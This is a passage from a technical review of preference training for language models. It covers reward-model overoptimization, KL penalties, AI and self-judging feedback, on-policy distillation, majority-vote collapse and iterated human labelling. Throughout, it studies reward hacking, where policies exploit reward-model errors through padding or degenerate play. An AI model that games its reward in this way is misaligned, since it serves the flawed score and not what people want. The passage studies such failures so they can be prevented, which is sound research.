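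It's less clear why moving the reference helps. In theory it only weakens the KL penalty. If the first round multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, a second round from the new reference multiplies them by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, and the result is the best policy for a penalty of $\beta/2$. Yet when Ackermann and colleagues kept the reference fixed and tried lower values of $\beta$, none matched the results of moving it. This limits Gao and colleagues' finding about early stopping, which may hold across penalty strengths but only with a fixed reference.

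Ackermann and colleagues think the shape of the reward around the policy explains this. In a run with Pythia 1B, the reward rose quickly after each reset and then levelled off. The gradient shrank only after that, and the reward model's loss on the policy's outputs fell with it. The policy had apparently settled where small changes to its parameters made little difference to the reward, and where the reward model was more accurate. If so, moving the reference improves results without repairing the reward model, by steering the policy towards outputs that the reward model already scores accurately.

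### Labels from agreement among outputs

Reward Learning on Policy, which Lang and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds fresh outputs to the reward model's training data instead of reweighting old ones. In the version that *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested, the policy writes 10 outputs for each prompt, and a separate language model groups the outputs that imply one another. If the largest group has at least four members, one of its outputs becomes the winner of a new training pair, and an output from another group becomes the loser. The reward model then trains on these *pseudo-labels*.

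Pseudo-labeling gives the reward model examples of what the policy now writes, which reweighting can't do. However, the labels come from agreement among the policy's own outputs. If seven of ten summaries contain the same invented detail, they are grouped together because they imply one another, and the labels favor that detail. The grouping model adds outside knowledge about which texts agree in meaning, but not about which ones people prefer. Pseudo-labels should therefore help when the policy is usually right and its errors are scattered, but do harm when many of its outputs share a mistake. Overoptimization tends to produce shared mistakes because it makes the same exploit common across outputs.

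Pseudo-labels did worse than PPO in three of the four comparisons. On TL;DR summarization, Pythia 1B reached 57.1% with pseudo-labels and 62.9% with PPO, though the pseudo-label runs varied widely (standard deviation 9.7 points). Qwen2.5 1.5B also did worse with pseudo-labels on both summarization and chat, while Pythia 1B did about 2 points better with them on chat. The pseudo-label method may perform better than it did here. The researchers wrote their own version because they found no public code, and on summarization they gave it two-thirds as many sampled outputs as PPO.

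### Ensembles and gradient regularization

A developer can also leave the reward model's errors in place and try to avoid outputs on which it is unreliable. One way is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and treat large differences between their scores as a sign of unreliability. *Worst-case optimization* gives each output the lowest of its scores. *Uncertainty-weighted optimization* gives it the average score minus a penalty that grows with the variance of the scores.

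Suppose three reward models give a padded summary scores of 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and a compact one 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The padded summary has the higher average, 1.5 to 1.1, but its lowest score is 0.5, compared with 1.0 for the compact one, so worst-case optimization favours the compact summary. Subtracting half the variance from each average also favours the compact summary, 1.1 to 0.9.

Both methods depend on differences between the models' scores. If longer summaries won most of the original comparisons, all three models may have learned to favour length, and in that case they will all score the padded summary too highly. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimization without eliminating it.

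Gradient regularization, the main proposal of Ackermann and colleagues, needs only one reward model. It subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared size of the policy gradient, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward. The reasoning is that small changes in an output rarely change its true quality very much, so a sharp peak in the reward model's score is probably an error. They tested it on AlpacaFarm with Qwen2.5 models, using GPT-4.1 nano for the preference labels and the final grading:

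| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty, moved reference | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization did best at every model size, although its lead over a KL penalty was under 2 points for the two smaller models. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure for the 1.5B model, gradient regularization's advantage was largest with the least accurate reward models. Moving the reference, which had worked well for summarization, was no better than an ordinary KL penalty at 1.5B and worse at 3B.

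The theory behind the method assumes continuous actions, which text doesn't have, and it covers only errors that form sharp peaks. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model could be wrong over a broad, flat region and that their penalty might then lead the policy there. They didn't see this in their experiments. But a reward model that consistently overrates length could have such a region, and a policy that settled there would have a small gradient and a high score even though people disliked its outputs.

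## Outputs judged by an AI model

Ensembles, reweighting and gradient penalties all rely on the reward model's original human comparisons. A developer can instead have a language model judge each fresh output. Such a model has learned from far more text than any preference dataset contains, so it might rate a padded summary as bad even though no labeller ever saw one. How much this helps depends on what the judge has learned that the policy hasn't. A larger model may have learned a good deal more, but a policy that judges itself gets no outside information, so it can improve only by making better use of what it has already learned.

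### Online AI feedback

Guo and colleagues' method, online AI feedback, prompts a separate language model during training to choose the better of two fresh outputs. The other steps are the same as in online DPO with a reward model.

Language models tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the judge scores each pair in both orders and the method averages the scores. When computing the gradient, the method treats the outputs and the verdict as fixed data, as ordinary DPO does.

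The policy was PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L. Human raters compared the online policy with an offline one trained with DPO on the original human-labelled pairs. On TL;DR, they preferred the online policy 64% of the time and the offline one 8%, and the rest were ties. The figures were 59% to 20% for helpfulness and 60% to 4% for harmlessness. A four-way comparison on TL;DR added RLHF and RLAIF. RLAIF here means reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's labels. Raters chose online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%.

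Guo and colleagues trained offline DPO and RLHF on human labels, but online DPO and RLAIF on judgments from PaLM 2-L. The large gap between online and offline DPO therefore combines the effects of new outputs and a different judge. Running offline DPO on the old pairs, relabelled by PaLM 2-L, would have separated the two effects, but they report no such run.

It does report what happens with smaller judges. These are online DPO's win rates on TL;DR, according to Gemini Pro:

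| Judge during training | Against starting model | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 82.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

All three policies trained on fresh outputs. With a judge no larger than the policy, online DPO lost to offline DPO almost two-thirds of the time, and using the largest judge raised online DPO's win rate by 46 points. Fresh outputs did not make up for a judge that was worse than the human labellers. However, Gemini Pro's evaluations may exaggerate these differences. Human raters gave the policy with the smallest judge an average of 3.41 out of 5, compared with 3.46 for offline DPO and 3.38 for RLHF.

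A judge can be useful even when it is smaller than the policy. On the helpfulness task, PaLM 2-XS judged the outputs of the larger PaLM 2-S, and the resulting policy won 77% of comparisons against its starting model and 59% against offline DPO. With PaLM 2-L as the judge, these win rates rose to 92% and 89%. Guo and colleagues point out that judging outputs is easier than generating them, which is the idea behind the generation-verification gap.

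Online AI feedback also made the answers longer, and both people and AI judges tend to rate longer answers higher. Among answers of similar length, those from online DPO still scored higher, so length doesn't explain the whole advantage.

An AI judge's choice between two outputs doesn't show how much better the preferred one is. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses numerical scores from the judge and fine-tunes the policy on its own outputs, with weights that depend on the scores. The scores agreed with people more often than pairwise choices did, and the resulting policies outperformed policies trained with online AI feedback in evaluations with GPT-4 Turbo and MT-Bench.

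Having a strong model judge every output is expensive. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment research, with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 acting as the expert. Training directly on Opus's scores sets the upper limit on performance, but the paper treats this as impractical. A second copy of Haiku therefore does the routine scoring, using a limited amount of written feedback from Opus.

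### Principles written in advance

AI judges were first used in preference training to provide labels for reward models. In 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares answers to harmful prompts using a list of written principles. A reward model learns from these comparisons and then provides the reward for training the policy with reinforcement learning. This approach is generally called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Lee and colleagues applied AI feedback to summarization in 2023, according to *Self-Judge* (2024).

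An AI judge can use written principles to apply earlier human judgments to new outputs. Suppose a developer writes "Prefer the summary that gives the main points in the fewest words." Months later, the policy produces its first padded summary, and the judge marks it down based on a preference the developer expressed before the summary existed. Unlike a human label, which covers one pair of outputs, a principle can cover any number of them. However, someone has to think of the principle first, and the judge has to apply it as its author meant it.

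Guo and colleagues tested this kind of control by changing only the judge's prompt. The policy's average answer length fell from about 120 tokens to 90 when the prompt told the judge to prefer "helpful and short" answers, and to 40 when it said "helpful and very short". No one had to collect labels or retrain a reward model. But the shorter answers were also less helpful, with human raters' average score falling from 4.08 to 3.72 and then 3.26, barely above the starting model's 3.19.

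The principle can also be as broad as "best for humanity", as in *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024). The judge, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, first answers the question itself, then criticizes the candidate answers by comparing them with its own, and chooses one. Policies trained on these choices improved substantially on benchmarks. But a principle this broad rarely settles which answer is better, so the judge must rely mostly on what it learned in its own training.

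### Learning from a judge or imitating it

If the judge is a stronger model, the policy might learn just as much by imitating the judge's own answers. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) compared such imitation with training on the judge's feedback. It started with the usual procedure of the time, in which a base model first imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts in ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. For the remaining prompts, GPT-4 compared an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from the fine-tuned model, and DPO trained the model on these judgments. The AI feedback could raise the win rate on AlpacaEval by more than 10 points, although Llama 7B gained much less.

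Sharma and colleagues then had GPT-4 write the fine-tuning answers too. Supervised fine-tuning on these answers, without any feedback, matched or beat the whole procedure for every base model. Adding GPT-4's feedback afterwards helped little or not at all. The pattern was the same when Claude both wrote the answers and gave the feedback. GPT-4 also graded the finished models with the same prompt it had used to judge answers in training, which should have favoured AI feedback. They conclude that much of the reported benefit came from using a judge more capable than the model that wrote the fine-tuning data.

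A toy problem shows how this can happen. It has 100 possible outputs, ranked by true reward. The teacher's outputs centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. A student that imitates the teacher ends up around the 80th. Preference training on the student's own outputs also improves the student, but hardly any of those outputs are as good as the teacher's, so it has few excellent outputs to reinforce.

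The same question applies to Guo and colleagues' results, because they did not fine-tune PaLM 2-XS on summaries by PaLM 2-L. That fine-tuning might have taught the small model some of what it learned from the large model's judgments. But Sharma and colleagues collected their pairs only once, before DPO began. A policy that keeps writing new outputs could improve from the 40th percentile to the 60th, generate outputs at that level, and improve again. It could even surpass the teacher if the teacher can recognize better answers than it can write.

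One experiment in the same paper swapped the preference data of two models, which bears on whether it matters whose outputs the judge compares. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of comparisons after training on pairs with its own outputs and 68.5% after training on pairs with Llama 7B's. Llama 7B won 45.0% with its own outputs and 47.6% with Mistral's. The standard errors are about 1.7 points, so neither difference is clear, and the choice of base model mattered far more. This is weak evidence about fresh outputs, since one output in each pair came from the teacher.

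Sharma and colleagues caution against extending their conclusion to human feedback, because people find it much easier to compare answers than to write excellent ones. For a language model, reading and comparing two long answers can take more compute than writing one.

### A teacher that grades every token

A preference tells the policy which output was better but not where the other one went wrong. *On-policy distillation* gives more detailed feedback. The policy, called the student, writes an output. A teacher model then reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token that the student chose. The loss is

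$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \Big(\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)\right]$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the penalty is $\log 10$, or 2.3. If the teacher would have given it 80%, the difference is −0.47, which acts as a reward.

This is the reverse KL between the student and the teacher. HyPO calculates the same quantity on its fresh outputs, but with the frozen starting model in place of the teacher, so the penalty can only limit drift from that model. If a better model replaces the starting model, the student can learn from the penalty. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from Thinking Machines, which sells model-training tools, notes that this can take a one-line change in reinforcement-learning code that already has a KL penalty.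 *Miles v0.1* (2026) explains that the code treats both log-probabilities as fixed numbers, so their difference works as a reward for each token. The stop-gradient in HyPO has a similar effect.

In one example of this feedback, the student answered a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan by doing the arithmetic without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher mainly penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from everything before it.

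Alibaba's Qwen team reported that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after imitating teacher-written text. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in about 1,800. In a similar experiment by Thinking Machines, on-policy distillation raised a model's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. The company estimates that further imitation of teacher-written text would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, but it extrapolated this figure and did not run that training.

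In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) found almost no difference in accuracy between distillation on student-written text and on teacher-written text. On-policy distillation normally uses reverse KL on the student's text, while ordinary distillation uses forward KL on the teacher's, but a developer with access to both models' full next-token distributions can use either KL direction with either text. The researchers tested all four combinations at two learning rates on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, with Llama teachers of 8 billion parameters and students of 1 billion. The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text.

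Because each teacher stayed fixed, this comparison nearly isolates the effect of new outputs, which was about zero here. The direction of the KL divergence mattered much more. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% in every setting, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%.

Reverse KL is less reliable because of its gradients. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 60%, the student gives it 0.1%, and there is only one other token. Forward KL raises the student's raw score for the token at a rate of $0.6 - 0.001 = 0.599$. Reverse KL multiplies the update by the student's probability, which leaves a rate of only 0.007. The student can therefore keep giving a low probability to a token that has a high probability under the teacher. A token with a high probability under the student and almost none under the teacher can produce a very large update. Reverse KL worked best on text similar to what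 the student writes, while forward KL's performance did not depend on the source of the text.

Forgetting depended on the learning rate. Average scores on unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the text made little difference. This counts against the idea in *RL's Razor* that fresh outputs by themselves protect earlier abilities, although the experiments in that paper used reinforcement learning with scores for whole outputs.

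Student-written outputs helped on harder problems. Students trained on arithmetic puzzles with three numbers did 10% to 15% better on puzzles with four if they had learned from their own text. This advantage did not reliably last through further reinforcement learning, and the best final results came from students that had started with teacher-written text. Student-written text with reverse KL also did better on longer mathematics solutions, but with only one run per setting. The students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models with long reasoning could behave differently.

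### What the teacher has to know

A high-scoring teacher does not always improve its student much. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compared pairs of teachers that shared a student. A 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same training pipeline as its 1.5-billion-parameter student improved the student only a little. After additional reinforcement learning, the same teacher improved the student much more, and the student closed a larger fraction of the gap with its teacher. The additional training had given the teacher abilities that were new to the student.

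The researchers then reversed the process. The student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been improved by reinforcement learning, and its teacher was the version from before that training. The student lost all its gains. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, the student fell to almost exactly the same level, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than the student. On the student's text, the two teachers evidently assigned high probability to nearly the same next tokens, and the larger teacher's higher benchmark score made no difference.

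Thinking Machines calls the reward "unhackable" because a low reverse KL always means that the teacher assigns a high probability to the student's behaviour. The reward therefore avoids one weakness of a frozen reward model, whose score can rise on text that makes little sense. But the reversed experiment shows that a student can match its teacher perfectly and still become worse.

The student and the teacher also need to reason in similar ways. Of two teachers with comparable scores, the one whose likely next tokens overlapped more with the student's produced better results. When distillation was failing, Li and colleagues could fix it by first fine-tuning the student on the teacher's outputs, much as Zephyr needed a round of training on other models' outputs before its own became useful. Li and colleagues also found that the teacher's feedback became less reliable late in long outputs,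 where the student's text differed more from anything the teacher would write, so distribution shift can affect teachers as well as reward models.

### A model that judges itself

In self-rewarding training, the policy judges its own outputs. It writes several outputs for a prompt, then scores each one in response to a separate instruction. High-scoring and low-scoring outputs form pairs for DPO, and the improved model writes and judges the next set. Guo and colleagues point out that the judge therefore always has the same size and architecture as the policy, so a developer cannot improve training by choosing a larger judge.

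By the data-processing inequality, this loop cannot add information about what people want. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain the improvement as *sharpening*. A model may rate some outputs highly but seldom write them, and training moves probability onto those outputs. Formally, a sharpened model approximately chooses

$$\hat\pi(x) \approx \arg\max_y\; r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x;\pi_{\text{base}})$$

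where $r_{\text{self}}$ is a score that the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ gives to an output. Their theorems use the simplest such score, the log-probability of the whole output.

Calculating the probability a model gives to a particular output is easy, but finding its most probable output is computationally intractable in the worst case for long texts. Choosing the most probable word at each step can miss it. Suppose one possible first word has a probability of 60% and leads to three equally likely outputs, with 20% each, while the only other has a probability of 40% and leads to a single output. Choosing the likelier word at each step gives an output with a probability of 20%, although another has 40%.

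With this self-reward, the best policy under a KL penalty raises the starting model's probabilities to a power:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

In the example, $\beta = 1$ squares the probabilities, which raises the best output's probability from 40% to 57%. With $\beta = 0.25$, it reaches 91%. Once that probability passes 50%, choosing the most likely word at each step will always find the best output.

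Sharpening improves quality only if the outputs a model rates highly are also the good ones. To check this, Huang and colleagues had seven models each write 50 answers per question, then kept each model's most probable answer. On six tasks, this often beat choosing the most likely word at each step. For one model, Phi-3.5-Mini, correct answers to mathematics problems were noticeably more probable than incorrect ones. They then fine-tuned some of the models on the kept answers, and much of the benefit carried over to ordinary generation.

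Their theory also sets a limit. If a learner can only sample outputs and see their probabilities, the number of samples it needs in the worst case grows in proportion to

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the most probable output. If the starting model writes that output once in 1,000 draws, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 draws per prompt to find it. Reinforcement learning can avoid this requirement if it deliberately explores new outputs and the set of possible policies has a suitable structure. The judge in this result is the starting model's log-probability, which never changes, so the benefit comes entirely from the new outputs.

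### Votes that reinforce mistakes

When a problem has a single final answer, a model usually judges its own outputs by majority vote. The model answers the same question many times, the most common answer counts as correct, and training rewards every output that gives that answer.

Suppose a model answers ten problems, each correctly 40% of the time. On seven of them its wrong answers are scattered, so the correct one wins the vote. On the other three it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Training on the winning answers until the votes are unanimous raises average accuracy from 40% to 70%, but the model stops producing the correct answer to those three problems, so later votes can't select it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how this failure develops during training, whereas most earlier remedies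 treated wrong votes as a fixed amount of error.

In this example, accuracy rises and then levels off, but real training often goes worse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes how such methods tend to help early on, but with prolonged training the reward the model gives itself keeps rising while its accuracy falls. In extreme cases, the model gives the same answer to every problem.

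*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traced the decline to incorrect majority votes. It compared three GRPO runs that used true answers, all majority votes, or only the correct majority votes as labels. The run using all majority votes improved and then deteriorated rapidly, while the run using only the correct ones remained stable. The votes had been getting less accurate before performance dropped, so mistakes were producing more mistakes. Removing the wrong votes is useful only for diagnosis, since identifying them requires the true answers.

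According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, unrelated problems can end up with the same answer because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Rewarding "7" on one problem can make "7" slightly more likely on others. Where a vote is close, that may be enough to change the winner, and training then rewards "7" there too. In the paper's mathematical model, this shared tendency grows whenever a small lead for an answer strengthens, on average across problems, the next push towards it. In an experiment that supported this explanation, removing the shared direction from the model's updates prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. Collapse was also worse with more training problems and with starting models whose answers were more varied.

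Adding more votes gives a better estimate of the model's most common answer, but that answer may still be wrong. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), training with majority voting collapsed sooner when it used 16 or more outputs per problem, as did training with most rewards based on the model's confidence. One confidence reward, self-certainty, remained stable with any number of outputs but produced little improvement.

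Some wrong votes may be harmless. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors across a whole batch push the model in a common direction. Many scattered errors can largely cancel out, while fewer errors that push the same way can add up. The paper describes the question of when label-free training works as unsettled.

### A second model's surprise

Majority voting doesn't work for open-ended requests because they have no final answer to count. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) uses a reward that works for any text. The reward is the average log-probability that a second model, the verifier, assigns to the tokens in the policy's output, so text that is more predictable to the verifier scores higher. The verifier needs no training, instructions or preference labels.

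This is close to on-policy distillation. For whole outputs, with $\pi_V$ as the verifier and $H(\pi)$ as the policy's entropy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_V(y\mid x)\big] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_V) - H(\pi)$$

The first term on the right pulls the policy towards the verifier, as distillation does, and the second rewards less varied text. Without any other restraint, the best policy would always write the verifier's most probable output. GRPO's own KL penalty works against this collapse, and Gorbett and Shirazi did not see it happen, though they did not test very long training.

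They trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on prompts from UltraFeedback, with a larger Gemma model as the verifier. In comparisons judged by GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the trained models beat their starting versions 52.5% to 71.4% of the time. Further runs with one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, show how much the second model contributed:

| Source of the reward | Win rate against the starting model |
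|---|---|
| Verifier with random weights | 55.8% |
| The policy's own confidence | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B as its own verifier | 63.0% |
| Larger Gemma verifier | 70.0% |

A verifier with random weights contains no learned information, but using one still produced an improvement of almost 6 points over an even split. Using the model as its own verifier, which makes the reward nearly the same as the one in Huang and colleagues' theory, added another 7 points through sharpening. Using the larger model from a different family added 7 more. Only this last gain, about a third of the total, can come from information that was not already in the policy.

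Gorbett and Shirazi also describe their method as matching DPO with human-free prompts alone, without UltraFeedback's preference annotations. The evidence is mixed. Their model lost to a DPO version of the same starting model, winning 44.0% of direct comparisons, but the two were almost level against a common opponent, at 36.2% and 37.6%.

### How reliable AI judges are

Strong models can be weak judges of some kinds of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only the 92 pairs of proposals that had clearly different scores and labels in which the researchers had strong confidence.

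Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so almost all of the models were statistically hard to distinguish from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the strongest models on general tasks. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

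Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it. That is a problem for preference training, where the judge always compares outputs for the same prompt.

A judge that is right 60% of the time can still train a policy if its errors are random. Each of its comparisons provides about 0.03 bits of information, against 0.22 for a judge that is right 77% of the time, so the less accurate judge needs seven or eight times as many comparisons. AI comparisons are cheap enough to make this possible. Consistent errors are worse, because more comparisons only reinforce them.

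Language models have a well-established tendency to prefer their own output. The effect on training depends on which outputs the judge compares. If a dataset pairs the policy's outputs with human ones, a policy that judges itself will too often pick its own output when the human one is better. In online training the policy writes both outputs, so a uniform preference for its own text cancels out, but a preference for its most typical text does not. Each round of training would then make that text even more typical.

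## What fresh human judgments add

When a reward model or an AI judge makes a consistent mistake, more fresh outputs only give the policy more chances to exploit that mistake. The direct remedy is to have people judge the policy's latest outputs. To measure what these judgments add, an experiment has to have the policy generate fresh outputs in every condition and vary only whether people keep judging them.

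### Feedback that stops early

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment on agents that played Atari games or controlled simulated robots. A reward model learns from comparisons of short clips while the agent trains against it, as in the later Atari study by Ibarz and colleagues. Normally the comparisons continue throughout training at a falling rate, with new queries arriving about half as often once training has lasted twice as long.

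In one ablation, the researchers instead gathered all the comparisons at the beginning. Both versions used about 5,500 comparisons per Atari game and 700 per robotics task, so they differed in the timing of the labels, not their number.

The agents trained only on early feedback did poorly. In Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Christiano and colleagues explain that an agent meets different situations as it improves, so a reward model trained on early play captures only part of the true reward. The earliest clips come from an untrained agent, which presumably loses nearly every point. Comparing these clips trains the reward model to penalize missing the ball but gives it few examples of winning a point.

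Labelling errors can't explain the failure, because in this ablation a program compared the clips by their true game scores. But the agent was untrained and began by acting at random, which is an unusually bad starting point. A language model can already write passable summaries before preference training begins, so early judgments of its outputs should remain useful for longer.

### Summaries and writing styles

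*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* compared the two kinds of collection with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In the offline condition, people judged only the original model's outputs, and the reward model then stayed frozen. In the online condition, they also judged the policy's outputs during training. The number of labels required by step $n$ of $N$ was

$$l(n) = l_0 + (L - l_0)\left(1 - \Big(1-\frac{n}{N}\Big)^2\right)$$

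where $l_0$ is the number collected before training and $L$ the final total. Halfway through, 75% of the later labels had to be in, and training paused if the labellers fell behind. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times, always on all the labels collected so far.

The results depended on the task. On TL;DR, labellers preferred the policy trained with online collection 71% of the time, and the offline policy often wrote inaccurate summaries. In two other tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in a positive or a vividly descriptive style. With 5,000 labels in each condition, labellers preferred the online policy in 50% of comparisons for the positive style and 52% for the descriptive one.

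The style tasks probably left little for new judgments to correct. Policies trained with 20,000 offline labels won only 52% and 53% of comparisons against policies trained with 5,000, so 5,000 labels were apparently nearly enough to train the reward model. The continuations were also just 24 tokens long, which limits how unfamiliar a policy's text can become.

The 71% shows that online collection pleased the labellers, not necessarily that it produced better summaries. Workers from the same company supplied the training labels and judged the finished policies, a practice the paper calls perilous. When choosing the best of four TL;DR summaries, the researchers agreed with these workers only 46% of the time and with one another about 60% of the time. The trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the post, and some labellers may have used copying as a quick check for accuracy. Fresh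 judgments can correct a reward model's mistakes about what labellers prefer, but they also pass on the labellers' shortcuts.

### Collection in rounds

Later projects mostly collected labels in rounds. Xiong and colleagues describe roughly weekly rounds at Anthropic in 2022 and at Meta in 2023, for its Llama 2 models. In each round, paid workers talked with the latest model and compared its outputs, and the developers then retrained on the enlarged dataset. Meta started with about 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the training mix as it added about 1.4 million new ones. To get two outputs that differed enough to compare, Anthropic used versions of the model from different stages of training, and Meta also varied the sampling temperature.

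Human evaluators found that the models improved significantly. But each round brought more labels as well as fresher ones, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from freshness.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the process under controlled conditions. They ran four rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The latest policy writes two outputs for each of 1,000 AlpacaFarm instructions.
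2. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labels the better output in each pair.
3. A new proxy reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, learns from the labels.
4. A policy with 410 million parameters trains against the proxy for 6,000 PPO steps, with a very small KL penalty.

All the judgments in these experiments came from the gold model, which answers more consistently than people do. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, human feedback often did only as well as feedback from a program that supplied 40% fewer labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the causes may include human error, disagreement between workers, and bursts of labelling that left other stages of play with few labels. Rounds of human labelling could therefore bring smaller gains than simulated rounds.

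The cleanest test in Wolf and colleagues' study used only the latest 1,000 labels in each round and restarted the policy from the supervised model every time. The first and fourth rounds therefore had the same starting policy and the same number of labels for the proxy, but the gold model had judged the starting model's outputs in the first round and outputs from the third round's policy in the fourth. The gold score collapsed and turned negative in the first round once the KL passed about 200, but stayed positive in the fourth. Labels on a trained policy's outputs were therefore more useful than the same number on the starting model's, at least for a policy that moves a long way.

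Pooling the labels from all rounds worked better still, especially at a KL between 50 and 200. Drawing a fixed-size sample from all rounds did only slightly better than using the latest labels alone, which suggests that pooling helped mainly by giving the proxy more data. In the scaling experiments of Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The setups differ, but going from 1,000 labels to 4,000 might matter much more than going from 100,000 to 400,000. The main experiments also don't test collecting all 4,000 labels in one round on the starting model's outputs, which would show what repeated collection adds for the same number of labels.

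With pooled labels, the proxy's average score moved closer to the gold score in each round, but the gains shrank after about three rounds. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds with every option the researchers tried. At high KL, the whole distribution of proxy scores also drifted away from the gold model's again in every round, which the averages did not show.

Combining old and new proxy reward models helped less than pooling their training data. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging all the proxies' scores or parameters did no better overall than using the newest proxy alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to pooling the data by the fourth round.

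### A repaired reward model and a damaged policy

New labels improve the reward model, but the policy trained against it may already be degraded. Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points for each round: the original supervised model, the latest policy, and a model with parameters between those of the latest policy and those the previous round started from.

Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. The mixtures improved steadily on average but didn't fix the runs that had overoptimized badly.

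The researchers attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that after long training the policy writes much the same output every time. Suppose it writes a padded summary in 99 of 100 draws. A pair of draws then contains a compact summary only about 2% of the time, so most of the new labels will be for pairs of padded summaries. Even a perfect reward model can do little in this case, because the policy rarely writes anything better to reinforce. Restarting avoids this problem, but it discards the earlier training and limits how far the policy can improve within a round.

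### The same label budget, spent before or during training

Xiong and colleagues held the number of labels fixed. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on helpfulness dialogues, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, UltraRM, in place of people. Every method had a budget of 77,000 labels:

- *Offline DPO* trained on 77,000 pairs of outputs that the researchers had collected beforehand.
- *Multi-step RSO* trained a reward model on those pairs, froze it, and used it to select new outputs for DPO.
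- *Hybrid DPO* started with 25,000 of the pairs and bought the other 52,000 labels over three rounds. Each new pair contained one output from the current policy and one from the starting model.

Rejection sampling optimization (RSO) is meant to draw outputs from the best policy for the frozen reward model. It samples from the starting model and accepts higher-scoring outputs more often. If a typical output scores one point below the best output and $\beta = 0.1$, the acceptance rate is $e^{-10}$, or about one in 22,000. The multi-step version moves toward the best policy through a series of policies, and with 11 steps, each step accepts about 40% of its samples.

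UltraRM also scored the finished policies, both on similar dialogues and on prompts from a different collection:

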